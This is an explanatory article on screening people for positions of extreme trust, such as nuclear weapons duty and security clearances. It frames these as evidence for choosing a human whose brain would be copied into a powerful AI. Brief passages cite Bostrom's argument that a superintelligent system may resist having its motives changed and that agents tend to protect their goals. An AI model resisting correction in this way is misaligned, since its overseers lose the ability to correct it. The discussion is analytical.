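# Screening and vetting individuals for positions of extreme trust

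## What would it mean to vet a person for copying into a powerful AI?

Vetting is the process by which an employer or government decides whether to trust someone with a post, and whether to go on trusting them once they hold it. Screening is the part that comes before appointment. For most jobs, it consists of a reference and perhaps a criminal record check. A few posts call for far more because one person who abuses them could do irreversible harm. Examples include officers who handle nuclear weapons and officials with access to state secrets. Space agencies also vet astronauts closely, because a crew in orbit cannot get away from a bad colleague.

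Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed a role that would demand more trust than any of these. Engineers would copy a person's brain into software, and the copy would become an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. Nobody has copied a human brain, and the technology may be decades off. But people can already study how to choose the person, because governments and employers have long filled dangerous posts and researchers have checked some of the results.

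### Why anyone would copy a person

The proposal starts from a difficulty in building an AI from scratch. Making a machine intelligent does not settle what it will try to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined a highly intelligent system that cares only about counting the grains of sand on one island, and argued that such a goal would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. Nobody knows how to write those values down. Bostrom also raised a problem of timing in a later book, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 20*. A machine that is still simple may be unable to represent anything humans care about, while one that is already superintelligent may resist having its motives changed.

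Copying a person seems to avoid both problems, because the copy would already have that person's values and nobody would have to specify them. An emulation is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person, called the template, would. Bostrom suggested that an emulation might inherit its template's motives, and might keep some of them even after engineers had made it far more intelligent. He warned that the uploading process, or later enhancement, could easily corrupt those motives. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a commentary on his book, calls this route "augmentation", which means starting with a mind that already has acceptable motives and then raising its abilities. It lists augmentation beside three methods for machines built from scratch.

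A sceptical memo from 2026, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, covers two versions of the plan. The more common one is to copy trusted individuals and run the copies at digital speed during the dangerous period when very powerful AI first appears. The more ambitious one is to augment the copies until they are superintelligent. In both versions, the engineering problem becomes a problem of choosing whom to copy, because a perfect copy of a cruel person would be as cruel as the original and much harder to stop.

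The memo also questions whether a human is the safer starting point, since language models trained on human writing already contain a rich model of human values, and researchers can look inside those models in ways they cannot look inside a person. A defender of copying could answer that a system may represent human values accurately and still not act on them, as the orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect. The main disagreement seems to be over whether such a system would act on the values it represents. Research on personnel selection cannot resolve that, but it can test whether someone could identify a person who deserves this much trust, as the case for copying assumes.

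### How far off a human emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters a great deal for vetting, because a simulation of an honest person could sound honest in every situation its training data covered and behave differently in a new one.

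By that standard the field is at an early stage. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, measures about one cubic millimetre, or roughly 0.00007% of the whole brain. Human checkers had fully corrected the tracing of 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No team has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain individually and simultaneously. Researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, about 86 billion, but they had to infer the wiring from coarse medical scans, and the simulation ran at least 65 times slower than real time.

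Even a complete wiring diagram would not be enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have long had one for *C. elegans*, a one-millimetre worm, and still cannot emulate the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that the diagram alone contains too little information, and wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the living animal.

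Two announcements in 2026 could give a different impression. In March, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), by the head of the start-up Eon Systems, presented a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed under the control of a model based on a real fly's wiring. A rebuttal, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, explains that the model issued a handful of commands, such as "go forward" or "turn left", and a separate body model that could already walk carried them out. A three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Anyone who judged a copy of a human by its manner alone could be misled in the same way. In November, Stanford University launched a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans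 to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The result would be a simulation based on many brains, not a copy of one.

Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, offers an optimistic guess of the late 2040s for the first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he adds that it could cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first human-scale models to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many individuals. A generic model would not be a copy of any particular person, so there would be nobody to vet. The question of whom to copy would arise only once engineers could preserve one person's memories and character.

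Advanced AI might shorten the wait. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even with superintelligent AI doing the research, a human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because cells need time to grow and tissue needs time to soak in chemicals. If so, the copies would arrive after the AI they were supposed to make safe, unless governments had agreed to halt AI development in the meantime.

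### The vocabulary of selection

Psychologists who study hiring use the terms predictor, criterion and validity to describe how well a selection test works. Suppose a supermarket manager has 100 applicants for cashier jobs and worries about theft from the till, so she gives each of them a questionnaire about honesty. The score is her predictor, what she measures at selection. The criterion is the later conduct she wants to predict, in this case whether the person steals during the first year. Validity is the correlation between the two, which is 0 if the score is no help in predicting theft and 1 if it predicts theft perfectly.

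If five of the 100 applicants would steal if hired, the base rate, meaning the share of untrustworthy people in the group, is 5%. The manager does not know which five, so she can make two kinds of error. Turning away an honest applicant is a false positive ("positive" as in medicine, where a positive test is one that raises an alarm), and hiring a thief is a false negative. She can reduce one kind of error by moving the pass mark, but this increases the other. To reduce both, she needs a better predictor. A low base rate makes screening harder because most of the people who set off the alarm will be honest.

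The pass mark should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A supermarket that hires a thieving cashier loses some money. When choosing a person to copy into a powerful AI, rejecting a good candidate wastes one person out of billions, while accepting a bad one might cause a catastrophe nobody can recover from. A sensible panel would therefore set an extremely strict standard and reject nearly everyone. That would help only to the extent that the panel's measures predict conduct. If scores are only weakly related to conduct, some untrustworthy people will still get superb scores.

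The manager can also choose between two styles of selection. She can select out, by rejecting anyone with a disqualifying fault, such as a conviction for theft. Or she can select in, by favoring applicants with a quality she wants, such as one whose last employer remembers him handing in a wallet full of cash. The two call for different evidence, because a clean record doesn't distinguish a person of great integrity from one who has never had a good opportunity to steal.

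### Three things that "passed" can mean

Suppose the manager hires a man and tells her own boss that he passed. She may mean that her checks turned up nothing against him. How much that means depends partly on how thorough the checks were. If she made one phone call, it means very little, and even a long investigation can find only what has left a trace.

She may instead mean that he is a better risk than the other applicants. To say so honestly, she needs a predictor with some validity. Modest validity is enough, because a small edge repeated over many hires saves the company money. But the claim only compares him with the other applicants, so he could still be a bad risk if they all are.

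Or she may mean that the chance he will steal this year is below one in a thousand. She then needs to give her boss a reason to believe that number, and the reason would have to come from the records of a great many similar people. Only this claim amounts to certification, which is a justified statement that the chance of a person betraying a trust is below a stated limit.

Ordinary employers rarely need certification. A supermarket has cameras and counts its cash every night, so a ranking of applicants is good enough. Whether a ranking could be good enough for choosing a template depends on the alternative. If the alternative is to build nothing, whoever wants to go ahead has to show that the risk is low in absolute terms. Some advocates of emulation expect other people to build powerful AI with unknown goals in any case, and on that assumption a human copy would only have to be less risky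 than the machine. The argument is coherent, but hiring processes only compare people with other people, so the panel could not infer from a candidate's top ranking that a copy of that person would be safer than an AI system.

### What a template would need

An employer who wants a trustworthy employee mostly wants someone who follows the rules, and the employer or the law sets the goals. An official with access to secrets has to guard them, and her opinions about how humanity should live hardly matter. An emulation powerful enough to reshape the world would have nobody above it who could enforce an order, so obedience would not be enough and its own values would decide the outcome. People would therefore dispute what to select for. They mostly agree on what counts as stealing from a till, but they disagree, often along religious and political lines, about what a good future is. A panel that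 selected for one conception of wisdom would face opposition from people whose outlook it left out.

Good values also have to hold in situations that nobody foresaw. Employers infer future conduct from past conduct in roughly similar conditions. For most jobs the conditions are similar enough, but no candidate has a record of living as software. One doubt raised in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is that even a flawless copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances so far from ordinary life.

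Vetting would also have to consider whether the person would stay stable, because the copying itself could change them. The memo points out that common drugs and small genetic differences alter memory, mood and ways of thinking, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change might drift as a long-term drug user does. In the worst case, the result would be someone "effectively drunk or insane". A thousand copies of one person would also start with the same weaknesses, so they would be less able to catch each other's lapses than colleagues in a normal organisation, whose weaknesses differ.

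Early emulations might also run faster than humans, up to about five times as fast by the memo's estimate. At that speed, an emulation would gain fifty years of experience in a calendar decade, and few people would vouch for anyone's character over that span. An emulation might also be able to edit its own mind. Bostrom argues that agents in general have a reason to protect their final goals from change, since an agent with new goals will not pursue the old ones. But he also observes that humans often seem content to let their values drift. No one knows which tendency would win in a human who could rewrite their own mind.

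Vetting can assess only some of this. Engineers would have to determine whether the copying preserves character, since interviewing the original can't show that; Carl Shulman has proposed testing the copies themselves. Other aspects of stability may well be traits of the person, such as how their principles hold up under isolation or flattery, and past conduct could be informative about these.

Current scanning techniques slice up the brain, so the person being copied would have to accept death, or at least a period of being dead. Someone might volunteer on those terms out of devotion or a hunger for power. After the scan, nobody could check an answer with the original person or compare the copy's behaviour with theirs.

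### Where the evidence has to come from

No human emulations exist, so nobody can test whether any fact about a person predicts how their copy will behave. The closest substitute is evidence from institutions that have tried to pick trustworthy people, where someone recorded what happened next.

Integrity tests, questionnaires meant to predict dishonest or harmful behaviour at work, offer the most direct figures because researchers have measured how well scores predict later conduct, though the misconduct is mostly minor. Security clearances involve much graver betrayals, and some people who passed the checks went on to spy. Astronaut selection is also useful because space agencies pick a handful of people from thousands of applicants for work in a confined and dangerous place, and look for excellence as well as the absence of faults. None of these people held power that others could not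 check, which limits what a panel choosing a template can learn from their records. Nuclear weapons posts come closest in the scale of what one person could do, and the armed services keep monitoring people in those posts long after they have passed the initial screening.

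## How do nuclear weapons programmes decide who is reliable?

The United States runs two vetting programmes for people who work with nuclear weapons. The Personnel Reliability Program covers the armed forces, which keep the weapons and would fire them. The Human Reliability Program covers the Energy Department, whose laboratories and plants build and maintain the warheads. Both require a security clearance and checks on health and habits, and both continue to monitor people after they pass.

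The military rules are public. The main text is the Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last amended in 2022. In July 2026 the department, which now uses the name Department of War, still listed the manual in its official catalogue, *DoW Manuals & Publications*.

### Getting certified

The manual grades posts by what the holder could do. A post is "critical" if the holder can reach a weapon and knows enough to tamper with it undetected, can help cause a launch, or handles launch codes. Submarine commanders, bomber pilots and missile crews hold critical posts. A post is "controlled" if it gives access to weapons without requiring that technical knowledge, as with crane operators, or involves guarding them, as with sentries. Cooks and clerks on the same base need no certification.

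Before a lieutenant can join a missile crew, she must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, based on an investigation completed within the past five years. Adjudicators decide her eligibility under a separate set of 13 guidelines. A specially trained clinician reviews her health records, including any from psychiatrists, and reports anything that might affect her reliability. She needs an in-person examination only if those records are inadequate. She also takes a drug test. People in some command-and-control posts can be given random lie detector tests as well.

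A certifying official, usually the candidate's commander, decides who is reliable. He must have enough contact with his subordinates to judge them. He reads the candidate's personnel file and interviews her himself. He spends much of the interview explaining why the post matters, what the standards are, and that she must report her own problems and expect colleagues to report on her.

The certifying official then weighs what he has learned under nine headings: personal conduct, mental health, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computers. Under each heading, the manual lists warning signs and circumstances that excuse them. For example, unpaid debts count against the person, but less so if they followed a divorce or the loss of a job. The official then makes what the manual calls "an overall common sense judgment", without using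 a score or pass mark.

A few findings disqualify someone regardless of the certifying official's opinion. They include drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, a revoked clearance and any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. The list also includes the official's own loss of confidence in the person, which restores much of the discretion that the other items remove.

Giving the decision to someone who works with the candidate makes sense, because he may notice things that no file contains. But he also has crews to fill, and he can certify her on an interim basis while her background investigation is still running, provided that she has an older clearance in good order.

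### Staying certified

Once the lieutenant is certified, her commander must keep observing her, on duty and off. She agrees to let officials check her medical, police, employment and credit records, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. The Department of the Air Force's version of the manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), adds a drug test every calendar year. She must report anything that might affect her own reliability and anything she notices that might affect a colleague's, and her commander may count a failure to report against her.

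When a concern arises about someone's reliability, the mildest response is suspension, which takes them off nuclear duties without starting formal removal. A commander might suspend someone who is taking strong painkillers, and must suspend anyone suspected of suicidal behaviour until a mental health assessment is complete. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the commander can extend it to a year.

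If the certifying official concludes that someone no longer meets the standard, he decertifies them and has 15 working days to give them the reasons in writing. A more senior reviewing official must approve the decision, which then goes on the person's permanent record. They can requalify if the cause of the decertification no longer exists and the head of their service agrees. Requalifying after a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder requires intensive treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation.

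Air Force policy is that decertification is not a punishment. An officer whose career depends on nuclear duty may still see it as one, which would give her a motive to hide a drinking problem or avoid seeing a psychiatrist. Nobody can count how often this happens, because people who successfully conceal a problem leave no record of it.

### The Energy Department's version

According to the rules reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, the Human Reliability Program applies to staff who handle nuclear explosives or large quantities of bomb-grade material, and to staff who know the weak points in the protection of shipments. It requires more frequent checks than the military programme. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification*, a certificate lasts no more than 12 months. Each year a supervisor, a medical examiner, a manager and a security specialist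 all review the person. Staff take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and people assigned to nuclear explosive work may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift.

Psychologists also regularly assess people in the Department of Energy's programme. A new candidate takes a standard psychological test and has a semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer covers set topics but can follow up on the answers. The interview is repeated every year, according to the text on FindLaw, and the Department's *What Is the HRP?* confirms that the test is repeated every third year. The armed forces have no such routine, and their clinicians arrange a mental health consultation only when something in the case calls for one.

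Energy Department officials must also resolve any doubt against the candidate, which means accepting many false positives to avoid one false negative.

The two departments are responsible for the same weapons but have different rules on past hallucinogen use. The Energy Department bars anyone who has taken a hallucinogen in the past five years, or who has had flashbacks from earlier use. The military bar on drugs that could cause flashbacks has no time limit. So a man who took LSD once at 19, with no after-effects, could qualify at 25 to work on a warhead but never to serve on the crew that launches it. The difference suggests that neither department has measured how well past drug use predicts unreliable conduct, and that both rules are reasonable guesses.

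### Reliability as the absence of bad signs

Under the military manual, certified people should be dependable and mentally alert, with integrity, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". But the manual gives the commander no method for measuring integrity, and its detailed guidance lists faults and what may excuse them. The Energy Department's *Human Reliability Program*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, likewise aims to identify people whose judgment may be impaired by illness, alcohol or drugs. Both programmes therefore work by screening out unsuitable people, and calling someone reliable means that a fairly thorough search found no serious sign of unreliability.

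Screening people out for signs of unreliability is easy to defend in nuclear work. The armed forces need many thousands of people who will follow procedure, and drunkenness, debt and untreated psychosis are all plausible reasons why someone might not. A positive test of trustworthiness would also be very hard to stage, because nobody can give a lieutenant a real chance to steal a warhead to see what she does. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the same difficulty in testing a site's defences against its own staff. A fully realistic test could endanger people, and staff who know that a test is under way will not behave as they normally do.

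Commanders therefore have to assume that small failings predict large ones. The assumption may be right, but the programme's own statistics cannot confirm it.

### What the decertification figures show

The best public figures are old. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled the military programme's annual returns from 1975 to 1990. In 1975, 119,625 people held certification and commanders decertified 5,128 of them, or 4.3%. The rate reached 5.0% in 1978, was still 4.9% in 1983 and then dropped. By 1990 the force had shrunk to 66,510, of whom 1,900 (2.9%) lost their certification. Over the whole period there were 66,133 decertifications, on these grounds:

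| Ground | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, civil conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation (1978–1989) | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 11% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

The services still have to report such numbers every year, but figures from 1990 are weak evidence about today's force. They do show how quickly an initial screening goes out of date, because everyone in the table had passed one. If 3% of certified people lose their certification each year, and the risk stays constant, about one in seven of those who start together will have lost it within five years.

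It is much harder to tell from such figures whether the programme works. Abrams considered three explanations for the fall in the 1980s: laxer monitoring, for which he found no evidence; better initial screening; and the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981, which he thought was the main cause. In surveys he cites, the share of service members who had used drugs in the past month fell from 27% in 1980 to about 14% in 1985. If he is right, the clearest success in these data came from deterring people by making it likely that they would be caught, and is weak evidence of anyone's skill at picking trustworthy people in advance.

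The count does not support Abrams's further conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. Those 1,900 were people commanders had found and removed over a year, and many had lost their certification for a bad attitude or a conviction, which does not necessarily mean they were unstable. The number of dangerous people still in their posts could have been much higher or close to zero.

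To test how well the programme identifies unreliable people, someone would have to leave suspect people in their posts and compare their conduct with that of colleagues whom nobody suspected. No responsible commander would agree to that. Decertified people lose access to weapons, so nobody learns what they would have done with that access.

Even that experiment might show nothing, because no American has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority. If one certified person in 100,000 would do so given the chance, there was about an even chance that the force of 1990 contained no such person. The public record would look much the same if the force contained no such person, if a perfect programme had removed one along with some 1,899 people who posed no danger of that kind, or if a useless programme had left him at his post, where locks and colleagues would probably have stopped him.

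### What certified people have done

Lesser misconduct is common enough to study, and some of it is violent. Abrams describes twelve months at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people held certification. In January 1989 an 18-year-old marine shot himself in a guard tower after weeks of talking about suicide and claiming to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. In July a technician who helped control a submarine's missiles suffocated an elderly couple in their home. In August police arrested a commander who had stabbed two people to death. The following January another missile technician shot two shipmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself.

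All four had been certified, and recent reviews had found nothing against them. The Navy later learned that the last man was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered gun and boast of being a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. Abrams chose Bangor because of these events, so they cannot show how often such things happen, and none of the four men targeted a nuclear weapon. But in at least two of the cases, people close to the man had seen warning signs of the kind the programme is meant to catch.

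In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had found the cheating while looking into drug possession. By the end of the month they had implicated 92 officers, about half of the base's launch crews. The pass mark was 90%, but many officers believed that promotion depended on perfect scores, so some of them probably cheated on tests they could have passed honestly.

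The exam cheating at Malmstrom weakens the case for relying on reports from colleagues, though it does not mean that an officer who cheated would launch a missile without orders. The manual lists a pattern of dishonesty or rule-breaking among its warning signs, and every one of these officers had a duty to report it. But when half of a unit has cheated, those involved cannot report a colleague without implicating themselves.

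Two years later, investigators at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming found a ring of airmen, including security troops, who were using and dealing in LSD. The Air Force disciplined 14 people, and courts martial convicted six of them of using the drug, distributing it or both. A careless social media post had exposed them; the standard military urine test no longer covered LSD. Guards must also meet reliability standards, and the Department of the Air Force now assesses them under a related scheme with the same essential requirements.

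### Safeguards for when screening fails

Nuclear weapons programmes use other safeguards as well as certification. Under the two-person rule, anyone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts must be accompanied by a second authorised person, and each must be able to recognise if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and a crew in another centre normally has to send a matching command. Many weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming them without a code from higher command.

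The military manual applies the same thinking to access. An uncertified visitor does not count as having access as long as certified people who could spot tampering are watching. A commander may not pair two people who have only interim certification, but can accept some doubt about one member of a team because the other is there.

The two-person rule makes misuse much less likely if the two partners are independent. If one certified person in a thousand would misuse a weapon, and partners are paired at random, both would be willing in only one pair in a million. But friends can recruit each other, and at Malmstrom a whole unit had picked up the same bad habit. Two copies of one person, with the same weaknesses, would be even less independent.

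An outsider can also coerce both people at once. Bunn and Sagan describe a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault would open only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves took the managers' families hostage and forced the two men to help steal £26 million. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which groups of insiders committed about a tenth of the crimes. Yet when Bunn helped survey nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold bomb-grade material, none rated a conspiracy of insiders as highly credible.

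They argue against depending on background checks because the checks often miss things and a person who was honest when checked may not remain so. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years. Even someone whose character has not changed can be coerced, and no check on honesty shows what a person would do to save their children. Some insiders also do terrible harm without being disloyal, apparently including Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001.

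Watching employees after hiring helps only if somebody acts on what they see. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, before his arrest in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his workmates to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague.

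These cases are all failures, and nobody can list the thefts that background checks prevented, so the cases cannot show that checks are useless. Bunn and Sagan do not argue that they are. They want employers to screen people and then protect the material as though the screening had missed someone. That protection takes effort because individual barriers fail too. Researchers tested 120 types of tamper-evident seal and defeated every one.

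### The president

A reviewing official must screen and certify each certifying official before that official can certify anyone else. The reviewing official needs certification only if other duties require it, so the chain of certification can end at that level.

The president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and no equivalent of the two-person rule applies. The officers who pass on the order confirm that it came from the president, but they do not assess the president's state of mind. The Personnel Reliability Program does not cover the president either, because it applies to the Defense Department and its contractors. A president could therefore have debts, a drinking problem or a history of hallucinogen use that would keep someone off a missile crew.

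One argument for leaving it this way is that voters choose the president, and a panel of doctors or generals who could declare the winner unreliable would hold a power that no voter had given them. The same objection would apply to any panel that chose a person to copy into a powerful AI, except that voters would not have chosen that person either.

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had served in Vietnam, was training to command a missile crew when he asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. He said he would carry out a lawful order. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. It removed him from the course, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

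## Do security clearance criteria predict betrayal?

Almost anyone who handles official American secrets needs a security clearance, including missile officers, who need one before their commanders start to judge their reliability. The clearance system covers far more people than the nuclear programmes do. *Security Clearance Denial Rates* (Jones, 2026) cites Congress's auditors for a figure of about 5.4 million in October 2022. With so many people to study, some of whom later spied, the government is better placed than any other employer to find out which facts about a person predict betrayal.

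### One application

Suppose a defence contractor wants to hire Ruth, a radar engineer, for a job that requires a Top Secret clearance. The contractor sponsors her, and she fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire with 29 sections. *Data Analysis of Security Clearance Appeal Decisions* (Miller, 2018) lists the sections, which cover her past addresses and jobs, her relatives and foreign contacts, her mental health, any police record, her use of drugs and alcohol, and her finances.

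Ruth has past debts to declare under finances. In 2019 she lost her job a few months after a divorce, stopped paying three credit cards and ended up owing $28,000. In 2021 she found work, saw a non-profit credit counsellor and agreed a repayment plan. She paid off the last card in 2024.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. An investigator compares Ruth's answers with police, court and credit records, then interviews her and people who know her. An adjudicator, not the investigator, decides from the file whether to grant her a clearance.

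Ruth's employer may want her to start work sooner, so DCSA can grant an interim clearance after some early checks. DCSA's *Mission Fact Sheet Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports about 91,200 interim decisions on contractors' staff in fiscal 2025. Jones describes a letter to Congress about 486 contractor staff who were refused a clearance in 2017. Of these, 165 already had an interim clearance, and for 151 of them the full investigation found a problem that they had not disclosed and the early checks had missed.

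### Thirteen guidelines and a whole person

Adjudicators in every federal agency use the same 13 guidelines, which took effect in their present form in June 2017. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI, had sorted an earlier version into five groups for a review of the evidence, *Examination of the Adjudicative Guidelines* (2011), and the current ones fit the same scheme:

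| Group | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Conflicting loyalties | Allegiance to the United States; foreign influence; foreign preference; outside activities |
| Health and habits | Alcohol consumption; drug involvement; psychological conditions; sexual behaviour |
| Crime | Criminal conduct (along with sexual or computer offences) |
| Money | Financial considerations |
| Honesty and rule-keeping | Personal conduct; handling protected information; use of information technology |

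Like the headings in the military's nuclear manual, each guideline lists conditions that may disqualify someone and mitigating conditions that make the concern less serious. The adjudicator must judge the "whole person" by weighing all the reliable information in the file, good and bad. She considers nine factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, their motive, and whether anyone could use it to blackmail them. She doesn't add up points. One bad fact can be enough for a refusal, as can a pattern of minor ones, and any doubt counts against the applicant.

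Under the money guideline, debt is a concern mainly because it may be a sign of poor self-control and because people who badly need money may do something illegal to get it. Two of the disqualifying conditions fit Ruth, who was unable to pay her debts and has a history of missed payments. Four mitigating conditions also apply: the trouble is some years old and unlikely to recur, her divorce and job loss were largely beyond her control, she took proper advice, and she repaid what she owed.

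Ruth's case is weakest in the two years before she saw the counsellor, because misfortune excuses debt only if the person "acted responsibly under the circumstances". If she rang each bank and offered what she could, she will probably get her clearance. If she ignored their letters and spent money on skiing, she may not. Leaving the debts off the form would have been worse than ignoring the banks. Deliberate omission comes under personal conduct, where repaying the money is no defence, though admitting the omission before anyone confronted her would help.

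An adjudicator who still has doubts about Ruth can approve her with a warning or grant her a clearance with conditions. DCSA's *FY20 Year in Review* (2021) describes a trial in which adjudicators combined conditional clearances with automated monitoring of the conditions.

If the adjudicator still intends to refuse her a clearance, Ruth receives a written statement of reasons and has 20 days to answer it. *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense* (Carney and Marshall-Mies, 2000) describes the next steps for contractors' staff. Ruth can reply in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where each side can call witnesses and cross-examine the other's. The loser can appeal to three more judges, who check that the evidence supports the findings and that the first judge followed the procedures. Most people who contest a refusal lose.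 In one yearly tally, Hakamaa, a writer for the trade site ClearanceJobs, counted 303 appeals that ended in the applicant's favour and 742 that did not.

### How many people fail

No agency publishes a national refusal rate. ODNI counted 964,138 approvals in fiscal 2019, but Jones points out that this total mixes new clearances with renewals. ClearanceJobs reports 3,793 denials and revocations at the Defense Department in fiscal 2020. The department's adjudicators closed 1,025,005 cases of all kinds that year, so fewer than 0.4% ended in denial or revocation. For the following year, Jones gives 1,810 out of 836,461, or about 0.2%. ClearanceJobs attributes the fall to the pandemic, which slowed the paperwork, so these figures partly reflect how much work the offices got through.

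Intelligence agencies have reported much higher rates. In fiscal 2015, the last year for which ODNI named the agencies, the CIA denied 8.5% of its new applicants and the National Security Agency 6.1%, while the FBI denied 0.1%. The FBI's rate may be lower because it drops people at an earlier suitability check, which it does not count as a clearance denial.

Many doubtful cases also end without a decision. Carney and Marshall-Mies counted 3,129 denials and revocations by the Defense Department in 1998. They counted another 14,703 cases, nearly five times as many, that the department left unfinished because the person was no longer under its authority. All of these had disqualifying information on file.

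Financial concerns are the most common ground for refusal, and came up in 378 of the 486 contractor denials in 2017. Mental illness, which many applicants fear will count against them, is almost never the sole reason for losing or being refused a clearance. The Defense Department took more than 2.3 million adjudicative actions between 2012 and 2018, and denied or revoked a clearance on psychological grounds alone in only 12 of them.

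All these numbers should be read with some caution. GAO checked 305 of the statistics that ODNI used to oversee seven agencies in one quarter of 2024 and found 63% inaccurate or incomplete. Jones notes that one agency reported deciding 839 Top Secret cases for contractors when its own records showed 142.

Even perfect numbers would not show whether adjudicators refuse the right people, because that would require knowing what the applicants did afterwards. The decertification figures have the same limitation.

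### Whether adjudicators agree

How well adjudicators' judgments can predict conduct depends partly on how consistent those judgments are. If two adjudicators would judge the same file differently, the decision depends partly on who reads it, and that part cannot predict anything about the applicant.

Carney and Marshall-Mies gave 15 senior adjudicators 13 real cases with the names removed, choosing complicated ones to make disagreement as likely as possible. Agreement within the group was 81%. Nine of the cases already had an official decision, and the group's recommendations matched it only 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Agreement must be much higher on easy cases, which are the majority. But vetting matters most in doubtful cases, and in these the result seems to have depended a good deal on who was deciding.

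The Defense Department's own quality checks look better, but they assess the quality of decisions, and a decision can follow every rule and still clear a future spy. In fiscal 2020, the department's reviewers re-examined 1% of national security cases and were satisfied with 97.3% of them.

### What the 2009 review found

In 2009, Jerard Kehoe and other workplace psychology consultants searched the research literature on ODNI's behalf to see what evidence supported the guidelines. ODNI's 2011 report combined their work with discussions among outside experts and among security officials. ODNI released the papers in 2016. This work remains the most thorough public examination of the evidence.

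The consultants sorted their evidence into three levels. Level 1 covered actual security offences, from careless handling of documents to espionage. Level 2 covered conduct that resembles a security offence, such as counterproductive work behaviour (theft, sabotage and other acts that harm an employer). Level 3 covered anything else of interest, such as whether a personality questionnaire predicts trouble later in life.

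They found very little evidence at Level 1. They knew of no study that had scored the findings of applicants' background investigations and correlated the scores with how those people behaved once cleared. This is the obvious way to test a selection system, and psychologists have done it many times with ordinary hiring tests. Most of the support for the guidelines was therefore by analogy from other workplaces.

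Some of the analogies are fairly good. People with criminal records are more likely to break rules in several kinds of workplace, though nobody had measured how much more likely they are to break security rules. The evidence that debt predicts rule-breaking was stronger, and some of it concerned security violations themselves. The consultants suggested that debt gives people a reason to sell secrets, and that the traits that get people into debt, such as impulsiveness, also make them careless with rules.

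If debt is dangerous because it creates a motive, Ruth removed the danger when she paid off her last card. But if debt is a symptom of character, repayment is only partly reassuring, because she is still the person who ran up the debts. The guidelines rely on both explanations, and adjudicators have no figure for how much weight to give each.

Mitigating conditions have even less evidence behind them. Adjudicators give an old conviction less weight if the person seems unlikely to reoffend, apparently assuming that such a person is also less likely to betray secrets. That assumption is plausible, but Kehoe and colleagues found no direct evidence for or against it.

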